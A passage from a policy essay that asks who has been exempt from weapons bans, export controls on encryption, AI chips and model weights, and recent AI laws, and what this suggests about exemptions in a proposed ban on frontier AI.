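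Even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. If Hegseth had wanted only to escape the two limits, he could have bought another company's model, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. Telling thousands of contractors to stop all business with Anthropic did not free the military any further from those limits, but it warned other suppliers not to ask for similar terms. A government that reacts so strongly to two restrictions would probably demand a broad exemption from any AI ban.

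The Pentagon might still obey a ban that Congress imposed on it. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" making military decisions, which would not apply to a statute, and he asked only for lawful uses. But a statute would restrain him only if it clearly covered the Pentagon.

### Which of these laws fit the critics' pattern?

The EU's security exclusion fits the critics' claim about governments best, because it exempts armies, intelligence services and the companies that supply them. The Council of Europe's convention treats security agencies in much the same way. But the EU's law and the convention both bind civilian authorities, and the convention can be less strict with private firms than with the state. The EU's biometric ban fits the claim even less, because it restricts the police, requires them to ask permission, and doesn't cover private companies acting for themselves.

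China's rules partly fit the pattern of exempting governments and large firms while restricting everyone else. A large firm or a government agency can use a model internally without the review required for a public service, but so can a small firm or a private user. The nudification ban offers no license to large firms, and its main exceptions are for investigators and intelligence services.

None of these laws supports the claim that large firms would escape a ban while small ones are caught. The Pentagon dispute is evidence against it, since the government tried to cut one of the largest AI developers off from much of its business and in June also restricted that developer's most advanced models. However, these laws mostly regulate how people use AI, and complying with them costs far less than a license to train a frontier model would. They are better evidence of which uses governments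 will keep for themselves, and so far those have nearly always included military and intelligence uses.

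## Who was exempt from bans on weapons?

Most AI laws now in force exempt armies and intelligence services. A weapons ban can't do that, because armies are the main users of weapons. Weapons treaties therefore show what limits governments accept on themselves and what they ask for in return. Some exemptions benefit only the holder. Others meet a safety need, such as testing gas masks against real nerve agent, and others were granted to get powerful countries to agree.

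| Ban | Who may still have the weapon | Limit on the exemption | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five countries | None | Nobody, except at civilian sites the five volunteer |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member, for protection, research or medicine | 1 tonne of the most dangerous agents per country | International inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any member, for protective or peaceful purposes | No number | Nobody |
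| Mine Ban Treaty | Any member, for training and research in mine clearance | The minimum necessary | Members report their own totals |
| US machine-gun law of 1986 | Government agencies, and private owners of older guns | No new guns for private owners | A federal registry |

### Five countries keep their nuclear weapons

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) comes closest to what critics of AI bans fear. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its peaceful nuclear activities. The five have no such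 duty. They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone, but they may help one another build them, as the United States has helped Britain.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows nuclear weapons only for the five countries that had tested one before 1967, so no other country can qualify now. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined in 1991. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by disarming, so it stayed out. Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Any of the five can also block an amendment, which needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five.

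In return, Article VI requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, number of warheads or penalty. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised that members must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, later sued Britain for failing to meet these obligations. The court dismissed the case in 2016 by its president's casting vote, finding that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began.

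The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. By January 2026 it had 12,187, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the annual survey by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. Most of the reduction came with the end of the Cold War. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 over the previous year. All nine nuclear-armed countries are modernizing their arsenals. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian forces, expired in February 2026.

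NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and complained that the conference would not condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. Many other governments wanted the conference to express concern that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement.

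The exemption was originally needed to reach an agreement, since neither superpower would have disarmed in 1968. The other members still gained from a treaty that stopped their neighbors from getting nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now, although alliances and cost, as well as the treaty, discouraged some governments. But the five exempt countries have kept their side of the bargain badly, and after almost 60 years the exemption looks much more like a privilege.

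### India's trade waiver and Australia's submarines

India later obtained one of the main benefits of membership without joining. Countries that export nuclear technology had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. In 1992, the group's members agreed to supply a country outside the five only if it put all its nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. In 2008, the United States asked the group to make an exception for India.

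According to *India NSG Exemption* (2008), India offered to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, accept inspections of the civilian ones, control its exports, and not transfer technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. It also repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. India could keep its weapons, and it left eight of its 22 power reactors outside the inspections.

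Six governments, including Ireland and New Zealand, warned that the deal would undermine the NPT, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. Critics also argued that imported uranium would free India's own supply for bombs. Any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could have blocked the waiver, but the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that members adopted it by consensus. Varadarajan (2008) attributed the change largely to India's growing economy, which had attracted commercial interests from around the world.

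India has not tested a nuclear weapon since it got the waiver, so it has not obviously abused it, though its arsenal is still growing slowly. Supporters could reasonably say that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting almost none. But Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty, never got the same terms. India got them because it had a large market and American support, so this exemption was mainly a privilege.

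The NPT also has an exemption for countries without nuclear weapons. It requires inspections of material in "peaceful" activities and forbids only nuclear explosives. A submarine's reactor is military but not an explosive, so the IAEA's standard inspection agreement lets a country withdraw nuclear fuel from ordinary inspections while a submarine uses it, once the country has made special arrangements with the agency. Italy and the Netherlands wanted to keep the option of naval reactors when governments negotiated the NPT, so this exemption also helped secure agreement.

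No country had used the provision when Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS partnership in 2021. Australia would get nuclear-powered submarines fueled by uranium enriched enough for a bomb. The partners promised to deliver the fuel in sealed reactors, and Australia promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. China argues that the transfer would violate the NPT.

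Australia expects its first nuclear-powered submarine in the early 2030s and shows no sign of wanting a bomb. The precedent is more worrying, because a less trustworthy government could enrich its own uranium, call it submarine fuel and move it out of the inspectors' sight. Iran has already mentioned naval reactors as a possible reason to enrich further.

### Everyone gives up chemical weapons, but not all the chemicals

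The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, doesn't exempt any country. Each member promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, keep or use chemical weapons, according to the text published by the OPCW, the organization that runs the inspections. Members also had to destroy their existing stocks within ten years. Russia and the United States, which had by far the largest stocks, missed the deadline. Russia reported finishing in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

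Both countries could agree because they still had nuclear weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) quotes a Soviet general who thought chemical weapons had lost their significance once nuclear weapons existed. Governments found it easier to give up a weapon on equal terms when their generals no longer valued it much.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose, so a waterworks can legally use chlorine that would be banned in a bomb. Members may use toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research and medicine, and for protection against chemical weapons. They may also use them for law enforcement and for military purposes that don't depend on poisoning people, such as rocket fuel. The types and quantities have to fit the purpose.

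For the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, a good purpose isn't enough. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets these limits:

- A country may have no more than 1 tonne at any time, and may not acquire more than 1 tonne in a year.
- It may run a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 liters.
- One separate facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
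- Other approved facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine.
- Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare it or admit inspectors.

All the larger facilities must declare what they made each year and what they expect to make the next. A country must also describe a new small-scale facility in detail 180 days before it opens. Russia once declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The cap of 1 tonne is 0.0025% of that, which is enough for an army to test masks and antidotes but not to fight a war.

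At the lowest threshold, the negotiators set easier terms for civilians than for soldiers, whereas critics of AI bans expect officials to reserve the easiest terms for the state. A university can make 50 grams of sarin for medical research without an international declaration, but an army must use a declared facility to make the same amount for testing gas masks.

The protective exemption meets a real safety need, and there is little evidence that governments have used it to rebuild their arsenals. The worst violators broke the ban outright. Investigators found that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine after the country joined the ban in 2013. In 2018, Britain blamed Russia for poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former spy, with a nerve agent, months after Russia had reported destroying its whole stock of chemical weapons. Russia denied responsibility for the poisoning. An assassin needs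 so little nerve agent that a country well below the cap could have enough, and inspectors would struggle to notice that any was missing.

Law enforcement is a more doubtful exemption. Police may use tear gas against a crowd, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare, so a government has more freedom to use it against its own citizens than against an enemy army. One reason for the stricter rule in war is that troops under attack might mistake tear gas for nerve gas and retaliate with something worse. But the exemption mostly serves governments that want to keep the chemicals their police already have.

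Governments have tested the limits of the Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for law enforcement. In 2002, Russian forces pumped a drug related to fentanyl into a Moscow theater where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. The convention did not clearly forbid this, and its members did not declare police use of such drugs as aerosols inconsistent with it until 2021, when they voted 85 to 10. In 2024, the OPCW confirmed the presence of tear gas in samples from the front line in Ukraine, which accused Russian troops of using it.

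### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also lets members work with dangerous material for peaceful purposes, but it sets no caps on quantities and has no inspectors. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, members may not keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, and each government decides for itself how much is too much. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five countries with the nuclear exemption each have a veto.

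Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, Soviet leaders secretly approved a massive expansion of their own program.

The Soviet bioweapons program eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. Leitenberg reports that at least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year if the government expected a major war. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug and vaccine company. By 1987, it could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science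 and Technology. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, calls the program the largest and most advanced in the world.

Biopreparat also did useful medical work. FAS's *Biopreparat* reports that about half of the organization's staff developed new weapons while the other half worked on cures and antidotes. A visitor could therefore have seen real vaccine research without discovering the weapons program.

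Soviet leaders had more than one motive. They distrusted President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was ending its program. The head of a Soviet delegation that toured a former American weapons site in 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. Security officers kept telling Soviet scientists that the American program continued. Zilinskas also describes the influence of Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biologist who wanted money for genetic engineering and reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

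Other countries had few ways to check whether the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments got detailed evidence only when the director of a weapons laboratory defected in 1989. American and British officials then raised the program with Soviet leaders as many as 15 times, but Mikhail Gorbachev denied it even though he knew about it.

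Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992 and promised to end it. Later that year, Russia agreed to let British and American officials visit its military laboratories, but talks on the visits collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Russia says it has no illegal program, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* points out that a normal drug industry has much of the equipment and expertise such a program would need.

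The protective exemption did not permit any of this, because developing a vaccine does not require thousands of tonnes of anthrax, but it did provide an excuse. Zilinskas reports that under Vladimir Putin, senior Russian officials have described the whole Soviet program as defensive. Without inspectors, other governments could not easily disprove such a claim while the program was running.

Exempt work can also become a reason to refuse inspections. In 2001, the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose secrets about its biological defenses and drug companies. A government that wants to build defensive AI could make the same argument.

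### Mines for training

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Members had four years to destroy their stocks, but Article 3 lets them keep some mines to develop and teach ways of finding and clearing mines. This exemption meets a safety need, because engineers need real mines to test detectors and train dogs.

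The number of mines a member keeps for training may not exceed "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Several negotiators said they meant hundreds or thousands, but the treaty gives no figure. Some members then kept more than 10,000 each. Campaigners noticed that several reported the same total year after year, which suggests that they weren't using up any mines in training. This was a mild abuse, because a few thousand unused mines would not help an army much. By comparison, Finland alone destroyed more than a million after joining.

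Countries that wanted to keep using mines could simply stay out of the treaty banning them, or leave it. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an attack. Ukraine could not do the same, because a member's withdrawal doesn't take effect while it is at war. In 2025 it announced that it was suspending its participation, which the treaty doesn't allow.

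The nuclear and mine treaties show two ways a country with a strong military can avoid a weapons ban. The NPT included the countries with the largest arsenals by exempting them, while the Mine Ban Treaty exempted nobody and took effect without them. A strict AI treaty would be of little use without the United States and China, so its negotiators would be under great pressure to exempt them.

### Old machine guns and new ones

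US law on machine guns fits the critics' pattern more closely than any of the treaties. Since 1934, owners have had to register their machine guns and pay a $200 tax on most transfers, which at first was about the price of a new Thompson submachine gun. In 1986, Congress banned private possession of machine guns, except those lawfully possessed before 19 May that year. Owners may keep these guns or sell them to approved buyers.

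Federal, state and local agencies are exempt from the machine gun ban. The law states this exemption explicitly, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill leaves courts to decide whether a "person" includes the government. Licensed manufacturers may still make machine guns for agencies, and licensed dealers may hold some new models to demonstrate to the police. Existing owners may keep the machine guns they had, but newcomers cannot buy new ones.

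Manufacturers rushed to register guns and parts in the few weeks between the vote in the House of Representatives and the start of the ban. After that, the private supply could only shrink. In 2016, the federal firearms agency counted about 176,000 machine guns that private owners could sell to one another, in a country with hundreds of millions of guns.

No official agency tracks prices, but dealer and auction listings show that they rose steeply. An M16 rifle that cost roughly $1,000 before the ban now often sells for $30,000 or more, about ten times as much after adjusting for inflation. The Army can buy a new M4, a more modern relative of the M16, for less than $2,000. The ban made M16s more valuable for the people who already owned them in 1986, but most people can't afford one today.

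Armies and some police units need automatic weapons, so the state exemption is partly a practical necessity. It is also partly a privilege, because it covers every local police department whether or not it needs them. Grandfathering was more of a political concession. Confiscation would have provoked far more resistance, and the ban was an amendment to a bill that gun owners' groups otherwise wanted.

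Officials have abused the exemption. In 2024, a federal jury convicted the police chief of Adair, Iowa, a town of about 800 people, of lying to federal authorities to get machine guns. The chief, who also owned a gun store, had claimed that the guns were for his department or for demonstrations to it, and had sold several for profit. His case shows that officials can use a broad state exemption for private profit if nobody checks what their agency needs.

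The law's effect on crime is hard to measure, because criminals rarely used registered machine guns even before 1986. They can now get around the ban with a small part that turns an ordinary pistol into an automatic weapon, and anyone with a 3D printer and the right design file can make the part at home. Federal agents recovered 5,454 of these parts between 2017 and 2021, more than six times as many as in the previous five years.

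### Where the comparison with AI fails

A model is much easier to copy than even a printed gun part. A stolen machine gun leaves its owner with one fewer, but a thief can copy Heron's weights without removing the original, then make another thousand copies for almost nothing. A treaty could allow one laboratory to keep Heron, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows one small-scale facility, but inspectors who found no violations at the laboratory would not know whether another copy existed elsewhere. AI chips are more like uranium or sarin, because inspectors can count them, just as they can weigh a country's sarin.

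Grandfathering would also affect AI models differently because they can be copied. Old machine guns became expensive because nobody could make more for private buyers. If a law let people keep and share an open-weight model, its price would stay at zero. It would lose value, though, as licensed companies and exempt governments moved on to better models. A company that kept its weights secret would be in a stronger position, because it could charge any number of new customers for access to an old model.

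The weapons bans also took little away from ordinary people. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts a chemical under its strictest controls partly because it has "little or no use" for permitted purposes, according to India's authority for the convention. Hardly anyone outside a few laboratories needs sarin, for example. But a frontier model that can find security flaws for an attacker can also find them for a hospital, write software and help with homework. Exempting all its peaceful uses would leave little of the ban, while a ban with only a narrow exemption would take something valuable from millions of people.

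The NPT let five countries keep weapons that their governments had built and held, but private companies have built the leading AI models. An AI treaty that let everyone keep the models they had on a certain date would therefore mainly favor a few firms in the United States and China. The two countries' governments would benefit only if they could buy, borrow or seize the models.

The NPT could also be useful while five countries kept their bombs, because each additional nuclear power added to the danger. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence mostly fear that its makers would lose control of it, whoever they were. If they are right, a single exempt laboratory could cause the disaster that the ban was meant to prevent. This objection to an exemption is different from the critics', which is that it would be unfair.

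## Who was exempt from export controls on encryption, chips and model weights?

The United States already requires licenses for some AI technology, mainly when it is exported. Anyone who deliberately breaks the export rules can get up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Ban Act. Officials have granted exemptions from these rules for decades, first for encryption and more recently for AI chips, so there is a long record of who got them.

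### How export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and most advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If one is needed, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial. A presumption of denial stops nearly all the exports it applies to, although it is officially still a form of licensing.

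A license exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a license if the sale meets certain conditions. One long-standing exception covers shipments by or to US government agencies. The controls can also apply to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, including the AI chips TSMC makes in Taiwan.

Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that gives a foreign citizen in California access to controlled technology has exported it to that person's home country, even if the technology never leaves the United States. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. If Heron's weights were controlled, the developer might need a license before an Indian engineer on a work visa could open the file. Rozenshtein (2026) warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers a lab needs to fix a dangerous model.

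Someone who sends Heron a question over the internet never receives its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this kind of access is probably not an export under BIS's past interpretations. The rules also exclude software that its developer has published.

BIS can impose a license requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, and the government does not publish it. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) reports that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In April 2025, Nvidia learned that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the existing limits, and warned investors that this could cost it $5.5 billion. In June 2026, BIS used such a letter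 to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

Congress has also exempted export controls from the usual requirement to consult the public before making rules. Mark and Scher want a similar exemption for AI licensing, so export controls give a reasonable idea of how their system might work.

### When encryption was a weapon

The US government controlled encryption as a munition during the Cold War, and strong encryption was still on its munitions list, alongside tanks and missiles, in the early 1990s. Americans could use any encryption at home, but exporters needed a license from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and so had an interest in keeping foreign encryption weak, advised on the applications.

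In 1992, the government agreed with software companies to quickly approve mass-market programs for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. The 128-bit keys in American web browsers had 2⁸⁸ times as many. In 1995, a French researcher found a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser in eight days, mostly with idle office computers. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

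Encryption export controls were looser for some customers and companies. Banks could obtain 56-bit encryption when most foreign customers were limited to 40 bits, and banks could later use keys of any length. From 1997, exported browsers could switch to 128-bit encryption when they connected to a server with a special certificate. At first only approved financial institutions could get these certificates, so an online shop could not turn on the strong encryption already in its customers' browsers.

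Software companies could also get better terms by helping the government read messages. At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department. The department let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain. Products that already included key recovery could use keys of any length.

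Lotus, a software company owned by IBM, made its own arrangement for exporting encryption. The export version of its Notes program used 64-bit keys but attached 24 of the bits to each message in a form that only the NSA could read. The NSA therefore had to guess only 40 bits, while other attackers had to guess all 64. Swedish officials who used Notes were unhappy when newspapers reported this in 1997.

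Programmers without a large company behind them had a harder time. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, and supporters had to raise money for his defense. The government dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. The export controls did not cover printed books, so anyone could take the book abroad and scan the code.

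Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a license as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995, and a district judge held that source code was speech. In May 1999, a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no proper review by a court.

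But *Bernstein v. United States* never became binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the controls were lawful. A developer who challenged an AI licensing law could cite both cases, but neither would guarantee a win.

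In January 2000, the US government let companies export retail encryption of any strength after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Programmers who published encryption source code online only had to tell the government where to find it. Exporters still needed a license to sell many specialized products to foreign governments, so sales to governments were more restricted than sales to private customers.

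Several pressures ended the strict controls, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999, and the controls were sending customers to those competitors. Online shopping needed better security, and more than 250 members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the restrictions. The government also risked a final defeat in the *Bernstein* case.

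Much of the burden fell on foreign users, who got weak encryption or had to look elsewhere for stronger encryption. Many Americans also used the weak version of Netscape because it was easier to download. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites, including the NSA's, into using the old export-strength keys.

Critics of AI bans can fairly cite the easier export terms for banks and for companies that accepted key recovery, since a student like Bernstein had nothing comparable to offer the government. But large firms don't always prefer a rule that exempts them to no rule at all. Microsoft, Netscape and IBM lost sales under the encryption controls and lobbied for years to remove them, which helped to free small developers too.

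### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required a license for these chips anywhere in the world and for the weights of the most powerful models. Its stated aim was to keep the largest computing clusters and best models out of hostile hands while letting ordinary trade continue.

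The control on weights covered closed models, those with unpublished weights, that were trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Heron would have been just above the threshold. Its developer could have trained it in the United States, used it privately and sold access to it over the internet without a license. But sending the weights to a hospital in India would have required a license, which BIS would probably have refused.

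An exception let companies from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories store the weights almost anywhere except China and other places under a US arms embargo, if they met security conditions. These companies also didn't need licenses for their foreign employees to handle the weights. BIS created no separate exception for military or intelligence use, although an American agency would presumably have qualified for the companies' exception.

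For chips, the rule divided countries into three groups. Buyers from the 18 allies could usually get chips without a license after certifying how they would use them. China and the other embargoed countries stayed under the existing restrictions. Most countries, including India, Brazil and some EU members such as Poland, were in the middle group.

BIS set the limits in "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so dividing a limit by that figure gives roughly the number of H100s it allows.

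| Buyer | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Company based in one of the 18 allies, buying for use there | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Approved data-center operator from the United States or an ally | At most 25% of its computing outside these countries, and 7% in any one country outside them | Depends on the company's size |
| Approved operator from another country | 5.064 billion per country by 2027 | About 320,000 |
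| All ordinary licensed buyers in a middle-group country | 790 million in total through 2027 | About 50,000 |
| Small buyer in the middle group | 26.9 million a year | About 1,700 |

American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 in India, more than all of India's ordinary licensed buyers could have bought together. Approval required an "intensive application process" and strict security, which large operators could manage most easily.

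The allowance for small orders is good evidence against the critics' claim that small buyers always bear the burden. At the 2025 price, 1,700 H100s cost about $53 million, and they could train the earlier example's 70-billion-parameter model in about 107 days. A ten-person startup could have bought far more chips than it needed. Small orders wouldn't have counted toward the national cap, which covered only licensed sales. A separate exception covered chips not meant for data centers, such as those in gaming PCs.

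Exporters could not have used the allowance for sales through distributors, which is how many small firms buy hardware, or for resale within a country. A startup in Nairobi that wanted eight H100s would have had to find a foreign seller willing to ship directly, sign a certificate about its other purchases that year, and rely on the seller to file the certificate with BIS. A large seller might not have thought such a small order worth the paperwork.

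The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also excluded open-weight models of any size, partly to benefit small users. It mentioned independent researchers who study AI safety and small companies that build translation tools. People could train an open-weight model further and keep the new weights private without a license if the extra training took no more than 2×10²⁵ operations or 25% of the original training, whichever was higher. The first figure is about three times what it would take to train the 70-billion-parameter model from scratch.

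The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, since there would be little reason to steal them. If a company had released an open-weight model more capable than Heron, the control on Heron's weights would have lapsed.

This exclusion is weaker evidence against the critics than the allowance for small orders, because BIS gave up little by making it. The agency knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged the benefits greater than the risks only "for now" and promised to reconsider if the risks grew. Oddly, Heron's developer would have needed a license to send the weights to one Indian hospital but could have published them for the whole world without one. A ban meant to stop dangerous models from existing would defeat its purpose if it included such an exception.

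Nobody ever had to comply with the rule's main requirements, which were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Just Security quotes the Commerce Department as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Officials were willing to offer small buyers the allowance, but we can't tell whether it would have worked.

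### Who can sell chips to China now

Large firms have since done better by negotiating with the president. In August 2025, four months after the letter about the H20, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses. Pillsbury (2026) reports that in December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its much more powerful H200, and AMD its MI325X, for a 25% fee.

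The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this policy into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now considers licenses for these chips case by case instead of presuming denial. It still presumes denial for faster chips. To qualify for the new review:

- The exporter may send China and Macau no more than half as many chips of that model as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
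- American customers must not have to wait longer for their own orders.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote use, and the sale must not break the existing rules against military use.

The limit of half is generous. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, China could receive 500,000. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 500,000 of them could in principle train Heron in about a week. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)).

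These conditions don't exclude small Chinese buyers, but testing, security and customer screening cost less per chip on a large order. BIS expected the change to add only about 100 license applications a year, which suggests a few big deals rather than many small ones.

Chinese companies face stricter terms abroad than at home, because BIS still presumes denial when they apply for a license to use the same chips in a data center in another country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the license requirement depends on where a company is headquartered. It is older than the Diffusion Rule, so it stayed in force when BIS stopped enforcing that rule.

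Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On 19 November 2026, BIS greatly narrowed this exemption. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. Smaller amounts remain exempt, but operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work between linked data centers.

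The same rule requires licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thinks these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass the chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). But companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

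This part of the rule fits the critics' claim fairly well. A Brazilian startup now needs a license to import data-center chips, while an American cloud company can buy thousands for its São Paulo site without one. An American startup would also qualify for the exemption, which depends on nationality rather than size, but few American startups build data centers in Brazil, while the large cloud companies do. The Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders would have helped the Brazilian startup, but BIS appears to have removed it with the rest of that rule.

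Congress may make the China rules stricter. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which senators from both parties introduced in April, would cancel existing licenses for China and block new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy. After that, Congress would get at least 30 days' notice of each license. The bill would affect Nvidia much more than a hobbyist because it excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

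### Governments, large firms and small buyers

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Chip rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Any strength at home; official exports exempt | No limit on use at home | No limit on use at home; official shipments exempt |
| Large approved firms | Longer keys for banks and companies that accepted key recovery | Far more chips for approved operators | No license for American firms in five restricted countries; case-by-case sales to China |
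| Small buyers | Usually 40-bit keys | About 1,700 H100s a year without a license | No general small-order allowance; small rentals to Chinese firms exempt |
| Published code or weights | Books exempt; online code controlled until 2000 | Exempt | Weights no longer on the control list |

The US government hardly needed an exemption from these controls, because they restrict exports, not domestic use. The Pentagon could use strong encryption in 1995, and both it and American startups can buy any number of AI chips today. A domestic ban would take this freedom away from startups, and from the government too, unless the ban exempted it.

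Foreign governments have often had worse terms than private companies. For example, the Diffusion Rule had an exception for firms that design, make or store chips, but not for those controlled by a foreign government. Officials gave their own government generous terms but were suspicious of foreign ones, and they would probably behave the same way in negotiations over an AI treaty.

Large approved firms did best in all three cases, though they also had the most to lose. Nvidia's biggest customers needed more than the 1,700 chips allowed, so an exemption by size didn't help them, but special status and negotiated licenses were worth billions. Small buyers mostly benefited when officials exempted everyone below a set threshold, because they didn't need a lawyer or a meeting with the president to qualify.

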